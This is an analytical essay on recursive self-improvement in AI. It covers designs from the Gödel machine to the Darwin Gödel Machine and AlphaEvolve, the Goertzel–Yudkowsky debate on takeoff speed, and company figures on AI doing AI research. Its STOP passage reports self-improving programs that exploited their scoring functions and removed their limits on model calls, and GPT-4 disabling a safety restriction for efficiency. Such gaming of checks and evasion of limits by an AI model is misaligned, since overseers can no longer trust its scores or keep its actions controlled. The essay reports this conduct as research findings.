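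Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. A rewrite would take ten hours, during which the machine would earn nothing, and would then raise its earnings to 1.2 points an hour. Switching now would earn 990 × 1.2 = 1,188 points, compared with 1,000 for never switching. But the machine could also keep searching. If one more hour of searching would turn up a rewrite that also takes ten hours but raises earnings to two points an hour, waiting would earn 1 + 989 × 2 = 1,979 points, so no valid proof could show that switching now is better. Schmidhuber concluded that the first rewrite proved better than further searching is the best one available, given the machine's resources and the way it searches.

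The machine could change any part of itself, as long as it proves that the change is good by its existing utility function. It could replace its axioms, build faster hardware, or even change the utility function itself.

Schmidhuber answered the objection that such proofs may not exist. If nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, he wrote, "humans cannot do much either". This answer is unconvincing, because people constantly adopt improvements that they have tested but not proved. Schmidhuber's own programs of the 1990s similarly modified themselves and later undid the changes that had not led to faster rewards.

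The demand for proof is the main reason the design has stayed theoretical. A machine with limited time has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful in that time, which may be nearly all of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of an apparently obvious improvement, a tool that lets a programming system run tests. The tool may work well in one setup but confuse the system in another, and nobody can settle by deduction which will happen. Schmidhuber's paper leaves open which theorems a practical machine should start with so that it needn't prove everything from scratch. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), researchers could not build a feasible version until they had capable language models to base it on.

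The main difficulty in self-improvement is finding a good change and knowing that it is good, rather than getting access to the code. A Gödel machine has as much access to its own code as any AI could have, since its axioms cover the effect of every instruction, and it needs no human language. If access were the main obstacle, this design should have made quick progress.

In 2015, Yampolskiy drew a related distinction between systems that search for provable improvements and systems competent enough to engineer and test their own replacements. He thought the first approach was computationally infeasible. The fundamental open problem, in his view, was whether a system could deliberately invent something more capable than itself.

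### A scaffold that rewrites itself

Language models made the second approach practical, because they can suggest changes that are much better than random ones. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a way to score it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, scores them all, and returns the best. Since the improver is itself a program, it can also take itself as the thing to improve:

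new improver = old improver (score for improvers, old improver, GPT-4)

The score for an improver is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of sample tasks.

In the main task Zelikman and colleagues used, a hidden rule labels each string of ten zeros and ones by whether certain positions contain an odd number of ones. A solution has to work out the rule from examples, some of them mislabeled, and predict the labels of new strings. The average score rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4. GPT-4 proposed several well-known search methods, such as keeping the best few attempts and expanding each one. It also proposed simulated annealing, in which a search accepts some worse solutions early on and fewer later. As far as Zelikman and colleagues knew, nobody had used that method in a scaffold before.

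An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five tasks it had not been built for. It scored 75.1% on a classic logic puzzle, compared with 21.2% for the original, but the gap was much smaller on a problem about assigning facilities to locations (22.1% compared with 20.6%).

With GPT-3.5, the same procedure usually failed. Only 3 of the 25 runs produced a gain of at least 3%, and the average score fell. GPT-3.5 proposed sensible changes but often implemented them badly, and some damaged the improver itself. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 had powered the first ChatGPT, so the model could hold a fluent conversation but could not reliably improve a short program that called it. This is direct evidence for Goertzel's order, although it comes from a small set of tasks.

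The programs exploited mistakes in the scoring functions, which people had written. One solution returned its answers in an unexpected format and received an accuracy of over 1,000%. Some improvers removed the limits on how often they could call GPT-4, which raised their scores. GPT-4 also switched off a safety restriction in 0.42% of 10,000 proposed improvements, with comments that this was more efficient. One of Eurisko's heuristics had exploited the same kind of weakness some forty years earlier.

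GPT-4 made fewer substantial improvements when the researchers described the scoring function in English instead of showing it the source code, a detail that favors Yudkowsky. But GPT-4 itself never changed, so Zelikman and colleagues wrote that their method was "not full recursive self-improvement". They also doubted that the resulting scaffolds were better than ones experts built by hand.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

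The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, works on a larger program. It starts with an agent, a language model in a scaffold that lets it carry out a task in many steps. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scaffold had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
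2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. It receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on a copy of its own code.
4. The software tests the resulting agent on 10 problems. An agent that can edit code at all goes on to 50 more, and the very best take 200 in total.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

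The last step replaces proof with experiment and keeps agents that appear to have failed, so that later agents can be built from them. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, the collection of real bugs, had scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench problems it attempted, up from 20.0%. On 50 problems from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, scores rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on all of Polyglot, and the first scored 14.2% and the best 30.7%.

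The gap between 38.0% and 30.7% is a reason for caution about the best score on a small test. With 50 problems, a score near 38% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The best of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one, so it tends to fall on a retest with more problems. With 200 problems, the standard error at 50% is about 3.5 points, so luck is a poor explanation for a 30-point rise on SWE-bench. Memory of published answers is also a poor explanation, because the same model produced the first and last scores.

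Two comparisons suggest that the self-improvement loop itself mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the agent doing the editing never improved. Gains came early and then tapered off. In the other, each agent could build only on its immediate predecessor, and one bad change made further progress harder.

The changes were sensible but familiar. The agent became able to view selected lines and replace specific text. It also made several attempts at each problem and had a model choose among them, so part of the improvement came from using more computation on each problem. The resulting agent performed about as well as the best open-source scaffold whose scores the SWE-bench team had confirmed, and worse than the best commercial systems.

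Most of the improvements carried over to other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the final one, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 23.0% and 33.0%. The new scaffold was therefore better in general, but how much it helped depended on the model inside it. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change that model, its tests, or its rules for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues hoped that later versions would rewrite their own training software, but left this out because training a large model takes so much computing.

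### Savings in Google's training and hardware

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, works on the software and hardware behind language models. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the results. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes edits. AlphaEvolve runs each new program, stores its score, and includes some of the earlier programs in the prompt for the next edit. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that the human defines the goal and the system works out how to achieve it. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines of code, but it can't work on problems that require manual experiments.

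Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports several measured savings. A new rule that AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to computers recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on an AI chip, by 23%. Google used this kernel to train Gemini, and the speedup cut training time by 1%.

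If the kernel now runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it needs about 19% less time. For that to cut total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel could not have saved more than that. AlphaEvolve would need to find 69 successive savings of 1% to cut training time in half.

Still, this is a real loop, since Gemini helped make its own training cheaper. Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better with better models. But a faster kernel does the same arithmetic as a slower one, so it makes the next model more capable only if Google uses the savings to improve that model, such as by training it longer. In this respect, AlphaEvolve resembles the optimizing compiler that Yudkowsky had refused to count as self-improving, although it finds changes that no compiler could.

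AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, and the new circuit passed checks that it still gave correct results. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the next generation of TPUs included a circuit the system had proposed, and that engineers now used it regularly in chip design. All these figures come from the company, but Meta has done similar work. According to *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta's system for writing kernels produced versions that ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as standard ones, and cut development from weeks to hours.

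### The successors of 2026

By 2026 researchers were trying to improve the self-editing process itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's design assumed that an agent good at fixing bugs would also be good at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers found that an agent can be good at one and not the other, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains. One agent might score 45% and have descendants that never pass 46%, while another scores 40% and has a descendant that reaches 55%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore designed to rate an agent by its whole line of descendants.

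Other systems changed how an agent decides what to edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same problem, which makes it easier to see which habit explains the difference in their results. It criticizes earlier designs for basing each edit on one agent's attempt at one problem. Live-SWE-Agent, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its tools while working on a problem. The Hyperagents system can edit its own editing procedure, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do.

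Scores have risen a great deal. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems, and 78.3% on the same set for a system by Liu and colleagues, which also reached 93.3% on Polyglot. But Liu and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.6, so the two scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the self-editing. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold had gained almost ten points just from switching to the next version of Claude.

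### Source code and weights

Except for the Gödel machine, which is only a theoretical design, these systems improve themselves by editing text that people can also read. A language model's skill at conversation or programming is mostly in its weights, which people did not write and cannot read in that way.

| Layer | What it consists of | How it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A readable program | Someone edits the text | The Darwin Gödel Machine's file-editing tool |
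| Training software and kernels | Readable programs | Someone edits the text | AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini |
| Chip | A readable description of circuits | Someone edits the text, and a factory makes a new chip | AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit |
| Weights | Billions of numbers | A training program adjusts them, given data or rewards | Reinforcement learning on programming exercises |

In a payroll program, the tax rate might be on one line, where a programmer can change 0.20 to 0.25 and leave everything else alone. A language model may also be able to state the tax rate, but its answer depends on many weights, which also help produce text about other things. Researchers can identify some of what models represent internally, and have altered single facts. They can't tell from the weights how a model plans a program, much less which changes to the weights would make it plan better.

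A model is no better placed than people are to explain how its weights produce its output. The computer uses the weights to calculate each piece of output, but the model's input is only text. If someone asks it how it added two numbers, it may describe the method taught in schools, regardless of the calculation the weights performed. Giving it a printout of the weights would hardly help, because nobody has a manual that explains the numbers and there are too many of them to fit in its input. At three tokens per number, the 7 billion weights of a small model would fill 21 billion tokens, which is 21,000 times the size of a million-token input.

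When Yudkowsky remarked that an AI "lives right next to source code", he assumed that this code is what makes the AI intelligent. This was true of Eurisko, whose abilities were in heuristics that it could inspect one by one. The code nearest to a language model is only the short program that runs it. A model that understood this program perfectly could make itself run faster but not reason better, much as a person who knows some chemistry still doesn't know how to improve her own neurons.

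The assumption outlasted the seed AI plans. In 2015 Yampolskiy listed advantages AI was expected to have over human programmers, including source code that is quicker to modify than DNA and the ability to inspect its own workings at a low level. Language models have these advantages with their scaffolds but not with their weights.

A system can change weights by training, without reading them. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that both trains its model and edits its scaffold. One of its tasks was to write a fast kernel for a calculation used in predicting the shapes of proteins. Scaffold edits alone produced a kernel 1.14 times as fast as the starting version, and further training of the model raised the speedup to 14.02 times. The paper attributes this to an intuitive knowledge of the particular chip that the model gained from training and that no scaffold edit could have supplied. This is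 one task, and the training may have made the model good at little else. *HELIX* (2026) likewise proposes improving the model and the scaffold together.

Training is closer to setting exercises for a student than to editing a program. Whoever runs it chooses the problems and rewards, then tests the result to find out what changed. Yudkowsky's premise about quick experiments is also much weaker for training. An agent can edit a scaffold, test it, and undo the edit the same day, but training a large new model from scratch usually takes months and a great deal of money.

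### Right about the order, less so about the reasons

Goertzel was right about the order. GPT-3 was conversing usefully in 2020. GPT-4 improved a small scaffold around itself in 2023, but by late 2026 nobody had shown a model drastically rewriting itself to become far more intelligent, which is the kind of change both men were arguing about. If any useful self-modification counted, the order would be reversed, since Eurisko was revising its heuristics decades before a machine could hold an open-ended conversation.

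His reasons have held up less well. He expected self-modification to be hard largely because programming involves long and complex inferences. Models have since become expert at many kinds of programming, and AI now does part of the work of building its successors. But this skill has not enabled any model to redesign its own mind by reading it, partly because the weights are not readable code, an obstacle his argument did not anticipate.

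Another part of the obstacle is deciding what counts as an improvement. Every system that ran depended on a person, or a test people had chosen, to judge this, and several found ways to score well without getting better. Goertzel did not give this as a reason. He was closer to right when he argued that programmers learn their methods from one another. Most of the search methods that GPT-4 proposed for its scaffold were standard ones that people had invented and written about.

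Yudkowsky can fairly reply that his forecast was about an AI designed to be understood, with its abilities in code that it could perceive. Nobody has built an intelligent AI of this kind, so the opacity of language models doesn't refute his forecast. Goertzel told him that his approach was very unlikely to lead to a seed AI in the foreseeable future, and so far Goertzel has been correct. But Yudkowsky could still be right that code would have been easier than English for a seed AI. Self-improvement has been quick in the part of today's systems that is readable code. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% in two weeks without a person editing its scaffold.

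The Darwin Gödel Machine, however, knew what to try only because its language model had learned from human writing and code. Eurisko had readable rules but no such knowledge, and it soon needed Lenat to tell good ideas from bad. So even among AIs that could read and edit what they ran on, the ones that worked well had first learned from people. This doesn't prove that learning from people had to come first, because few researchers have tried to build an intelligent machine out of readable code since the 1980s. None of them had anything like the money and computing power that companies now devote to language models.

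## Whether the order changes how fast AI passes the human level

A machine that learns from people before it can rework its own mind might reach human level and then stay there for some time. Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed on this in June 2002, during their dispute about code and language. Goertzel wrote that if Yudkowsky's approach produced a seed AI first, "the gap between human level and vastly superhuman level intelligence would be less", and Yudkowsky replied, "Quite." Both men therefore expected a shorter gap if code came first than if language did.

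They must have meant a gap in time, because the distance in ability between two fixed levels doesn't depend on how a machine gets from one to the other. The discussion's subject line was also about how "hard" a Singularity to expect, and in this circle "hard" meant sudden.

### Why code first should shorten the gap

Goertzel based his conclusion on the view that rewriting one's own code intelligently is harder than mastering human language. An AI built his way would talk with people, solve problems with them and pick up their habits of thought before it could do such rewriting. Yudkowsky's approach would produce an AI that could already rewrite its own code intelligently by the time it matched people at everything else.

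Yudkowsky rejected the premise because he thought code was the easier subject, but he could still accept the conclusion. If an AI's understanding of code is ahead at every stage, it will still be ahead when the AI reaches the human level, so the AI can start redesigning itself at once.

Suppose a machine counts as human-level when it scores 100 in both language and programming, and can redesign itself drastically once it scores 150 in programming. Starting from zero, one machine gains 10 points a year in language and 15 in programming, while another gains 15 in language and 10 in programming. Both reach the human level in year 10, when the slower skill gets to 100. The first machine has 150 in programming by then and can start redesigning itself immediately, but the second has to wait until year 15.

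The example works only if programming skill is all that a human-level AI lacks. If it also needs a new chip factory, or a year of computing for each experiment, both machines must wait, and the order matters less. The two approaches also differed in more than the order of abilities. Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose abilities were in code it could read, which would make redesign easier at any level of programming skill.

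Neither man said in the message how long either gap would be. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book, gives his categories for the time between human-level machines and superintelligence. A slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Goertzel and Yudkowsky would be right that putting code first shortens the gap, but the takeoff would still be slow, if the gap fell from fifty years to twenty.

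### Yudkowsky's case against a long stay

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky expected any AI to pass through the human range quickly, including one that learned language first. His main argument was that the human level is not special among possible levels of intelligence. Humans are at that level, he argued, because they were the first subspecies clever enough to build up a culture and start asking questions about intelligence. An AI would reach that level and stay there only if every route to further improvement were closed at the same point, which he considered "too much coincidence".

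One of those routes was hardware. He wrote that human ancestors took about five million years to increase the capacity of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, sixfold relative to other primates. Computing power per dollar was doubling every 18 months, so a sixfold increase would take about 2.6 doublings, or 3.9 years. He granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, but still found the comparison impressive.

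He thought the argument was twice as strong for a seed AI, because its improvements can lead to further improvements. He concluded that AIs well below or well above the human level could last, but a human-equivalent AI could not.

The argument from coincidence is weaker for language models than for the AI he had in mind. There is reason to expect a model trained to predict human writing to improve more slowly near the human level, since people wrote nearly everything it learns from. It can still pass that level by combining the knowledge of many specialists, or through reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer. But such checks are much easier to find for code than for deciding which research question is worth a year's work. A machine that learns from human language may therefore pass people quickly in some skills and stay near them in others, which is another reason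 to expect a longer gap when language comes first.

Yudkowsky had once expected the delay to come earlier. In *Singularity Analysis* in 1998, he predicted that progress would stall while an AI did not yet understand its own architecture and could "only optimize optimizers". Its intelligence would rise sharply once it could program better than its makers. The following year he objected to a discussion of machines that program about as well as people, and wanted people to ask instead about "incredibly fast but blazingly stupid coding", or about coding entirely beyond human ability.

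AI took a few years to cross the human range in contest programming. AlphaCode finished near the middle of the field in February 2022, and OpenAI's system beat the best student team a little over three and a half years later, in September 2025. The interval is only approximate because the contests and systems differed. It is much longer than the minutes or days of a fast takeoff, and much shorter than a human career. People did most of the work of improving the systems during those years, so the interval shows little about how fast a self-improving AI would progress.

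### When improvement sustains itself

Whether an AI rises above the human range on its own depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. In a 1998 message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky saw only two possibilities, that each gain in intelligence makes the AI efficient enough to "sustain the reaction" or that it doesn't. He therefore expected sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks, with slow progress only when people intervened or added computing power. In *Levels of Organization* he compared the process to a row of dominoes, where the size of the first domino matters less than the spacing of the rest.

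Suppose an AI makes a change that raises its ability by 10 points, and each gain allows a further gain r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and they never add up to more than 20. For any r below 1,

total gain = first gain / (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, the total is 100 points, five times as much, but the gains still shrink toward zero. If r is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last. The tenth gain after the first is about 26 points, and the gains keep growing until r falls or an outside resource runs out.

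An AI can help researchers a great deal even if its r is well below 1. Suppose a laboratory's researchers contribute 10 points of improvement every year, and r is 0.5. Each year's 10 points eventually lead to 10 more, so in the long run the laboratory progresses twice as fast as it would without the AI. If r is 0.75, it progresses four times as fast. In both cases, progress slows toward zero if the researchers stop, so a large speedup does not show that the loop can sustain itself.

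The value of r can also change. Bostrom's model, as *Superintelligence 6* presents it, divides the effort going into a system by the difficulty of improving it further:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

If AI triples a laboratory's effective effort while the next improvement becomes twice as hard to find, progress is one and a half times as fast. If the next improvement is six times as hard to find, progress falls to half its old speed, even with the AI's help. Yudkowsky later put this problem in economic terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

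This arithmetic has no term for programming or conversation, so early skill at programming matters only if it raises r. If experiments are slow or good ideas are scarce, r can stay low even when a machine programs brilliantly. By 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures relevant to this question.

### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

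Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March, the company polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

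Even a correct estimate of personal output would not measure the pace of AI progress, because work that AI speeds up soon has to wait for work that it doesn't. Suppose an engineer used to spend four days writing a piece of software and one day reviewing it. If Claude now writes it instantly, but the engineer reviews it as carefully as before, each piece takes one day instead of five. The engineer finishes five times as much work, and faster writing can't raise that any further. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company for this reason.

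The company also uses Claude for part of the reviewing. It ran the automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. That makes the reviewer a valuable check, but not enough on its own.

Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The starting program had a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't imply a 52-fold speedup in real training. But the comparison between models is fair, and it shows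 how quickly machines have improved at the kind of experiment that Yudkowsky thought favored code.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, which was how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week of work, and the agents closed 97%. If the two scores were 60 and 80, for example, the humans would have reached 64.6 and the agents 79.4. The agents designed every experiment themselves and needed 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

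However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A method that works well in a small, quick test may help much less with a full-size model.

### Judgment about what to try next

If research is mostly a series of decisions about the next step, an AI that made those decisions well could replace much of what people still do. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions from January to March 2026 when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

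The comparison favors the models because it includes only cases where the person had chosen badly. Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments where the person had chosen a good next step, and the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have favored the models in both tests. Together, the tests suggest that Claude could often improve on a researcher's choice when the researcher was going wrong, but was still well short of a researcher who was doing well.

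Anthropic gives two replies to the claim that the need for human judgment will slow AI progress. The first is that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. The second is that even if Claude never develops good research judgment, each person can direct far more work than before. Both points are reasonable, but in the second case people still direct the research, so a laboratory could become much faster and still depend on them completely. It seems to depend on them for now, since METR's staff found nothing useful among the AI tests that models designed for them in November 2026.

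### What "leads" means

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure is based on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can do most of a task from beginning to end after a high-level prompt, while a person supervises.

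The share of the work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, explains how Anthropic made the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the automation levels.

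So the company's own models supplied both the evidence and the ratings. A human researcher may spend an afternoon deciding that a project is worth doing and leave almost no trace, while an agent records every command it runs. A judge working from these records could easily overrate the agent, and a second Claude might make the same mistake as the first. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, because a constant bias would affect both months. Ratings of a sample of the same tasks by people outside the company would make it more reliable still. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key measures, according to Raj.

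The share of tasks Claude leads can also differ from its share of progress. If Claude leads 26 routine tasks out of 100 and people lead the four that determine what the next model will be like, most of the progress still depends on those four. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so people can hardly have been watching most of them closely. The number of agents is a much better guide to how much work they did than to how important it was.

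### OpenAI's research intern

In the same month, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company had set this goal a year earlier, and it plans to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) says that later system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

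More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. That count excludes failed tasks, so the agents must have finished fewer than half of the tasks they attempted at that length without help.

OpenAI also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of a human researcher. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. For example, a researcher who has three agents try the same idea and discards two of the results triples the agents' workdays without tripling the progress.

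### Third epoch or fourth

Yudkowsky's 2002 scale from human-driven to AI-driven improvement fits these laboratories well. In its third epoch, the AI has taken over a significant part of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives almost all the progress. One Anthropic employee described the work similarly in 2026, saying that "humans have ideas" and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

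He also expected that in this epoch the AI's programming skill might become critical to keeping the AI running. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. In another case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting responsible.

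Some of the work already fits the fourth epoch, in which the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. The agents that studied weak supervisors proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, as researchers do. Claude is now better than the programmers at tasks with a fixed goal, such as speeding up a training program, which would put that activity beyond the fourth epoch. Overall, late 2026 therefore fits the third epoch best, since engineering is well ahead of it but the choice of goals lowers the average.

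Yudkowsky's description only loosely fits Claude's work. He was describing one AI working on its own parts. Claude writes software for a company, and some of that software, such as code for a chat service or an internal tool, doesn't affect how intelligent the next Claude will be. When the work does affect the next model, the effect usually comes through a training run, which improves a successor rather than the Claude that wrote the code.

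He also imagined that the programmers might stay ahead in the fourth epoch because there were more of them, or because the AI was slow. Instead, with tens of thousands of agents at work, the AI has far more working time than the staff, and people stay ahead because of their judgment. This affects how long the gap lasts, because a company can buy more agents much more easily than better judgment.

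### What would show the next epoch

The AI as a whole would reach the fourth epoch, the next on the 2002 scale, once it contributed creative improvements of its own, even if people's were still better. Yudkowsky expected a stage of rough equality after that. Lines of code and agent-workdays can't show whether AI has reached either stage, because both measures could rise tenfold while people still supplied every important idea.

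A direct test would give three teams the same computing budget and the same starting model for three months. One team would be people without AI, another AI without people, and the third people working with AI. If the people improved the model by 10 points and the AI by 5, through ideas of the same kind, the AI would be in the fourth epoch. If each improved it by 10, the AI would have reached rough equality, whatever share of the code it wrote. No laboratory is likely to stop its staff from using AI for three months, but a smaller test on a medium-sized model would be feasible.

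Anthropic could also repeat its study of next steps on a random sample of moments, with judges who didn't know which proposals came from a person. A result near 50% would mean the model's everyday research decisions were about as good as the staff's. The two existing results, 64% and about 20%, can't simply be averaged, because nobody has reported how common good and bad decisions are in ordinary work.

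The share of work at AL5 would be more revealing than the share at AL4, because a company could reach 100% at AL4 with people still choosing every goal. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AI at AL5 would identify a problem, decide what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person. It would therefore choose at least some of the goals itself.

Reaching equality would not show whether the loop can sustain itself. To estimate r, a laboratory could ask each generation of a model to improve the next with fixed amounts of computing and human time, and compare the gains. Gains of 10, 9 and 8.1 points would put r at 0.9, meaning the process is running down, while gains of 10, 11 and 12.1 would put it at 1.1, meaning the process is building up. Anthropic's speed test has the right form because it gives every model the same task, but the program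 Claude improves in it is small and isn't used to make the next Claude.

### Judging the claim about the gap

Goertzel and Yudkowsky compared two possible histories, and only one of them has happened. Nobody has built an intelligent AI by Yudkowsky's approach, so we can't compare how long the two kinds of AI take to go from human level to vastly superhuman. Even for language models, that time can't be fully measured, because no AI was vastly superhuman across the board by late 2026.

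It is also unclear when the second gap began. Yudkowsky wrote in *Levels of Organization* that there was no reason to expect an AI to have a humanlike balance of skills, and he was right. Language models could pass for people in short chats by 2025 and beat the best student programmers that September, but they still chose research directions less well than good researchers in 2026. The gap has already lasted more than a year if conversation marks the human level, but it hasn't started if research judgment does.

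The choice of starting date matters because the reasoning of 2002 gives a different answer for each. If we count from useful conversation, the history so far fits what both men expected if language came first. GPT-3 could talk in 2020, and six years later people were still directing the improvement of its successors. If we count from the day an AI matches good researchers at everything, the gap might be short. Programming has advanced faster than judgment since GPT-3, so that AI will presumably already be an expert programmer, like the first machine in the example with the point scores. The delay that Goertzel expected from a lack of programming skill may therefore be over before AI reaches the human level in research.

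Neither man included the delay from training and testing each new model. If it took ten generations of models to get from human-level research to vastly superhuman intelligence, and each generation needed four months of training and testing, the transition would take more than three years however well the AI could program. Anthropic expects that the pace in a fully self-improving laboratory would depend on the supply of computing, or on how quickly the AI found ways to need less of it. Programming skill can help reduce the computing needed, as it already has by making training software faster, but it can't supply more chips.

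Companies could also lengthen the gap on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier, and IT之家 reports that a slowdown would be expected to change the automation figures. A long gap after such an agreement would not be evidence of whether code or language had come first.
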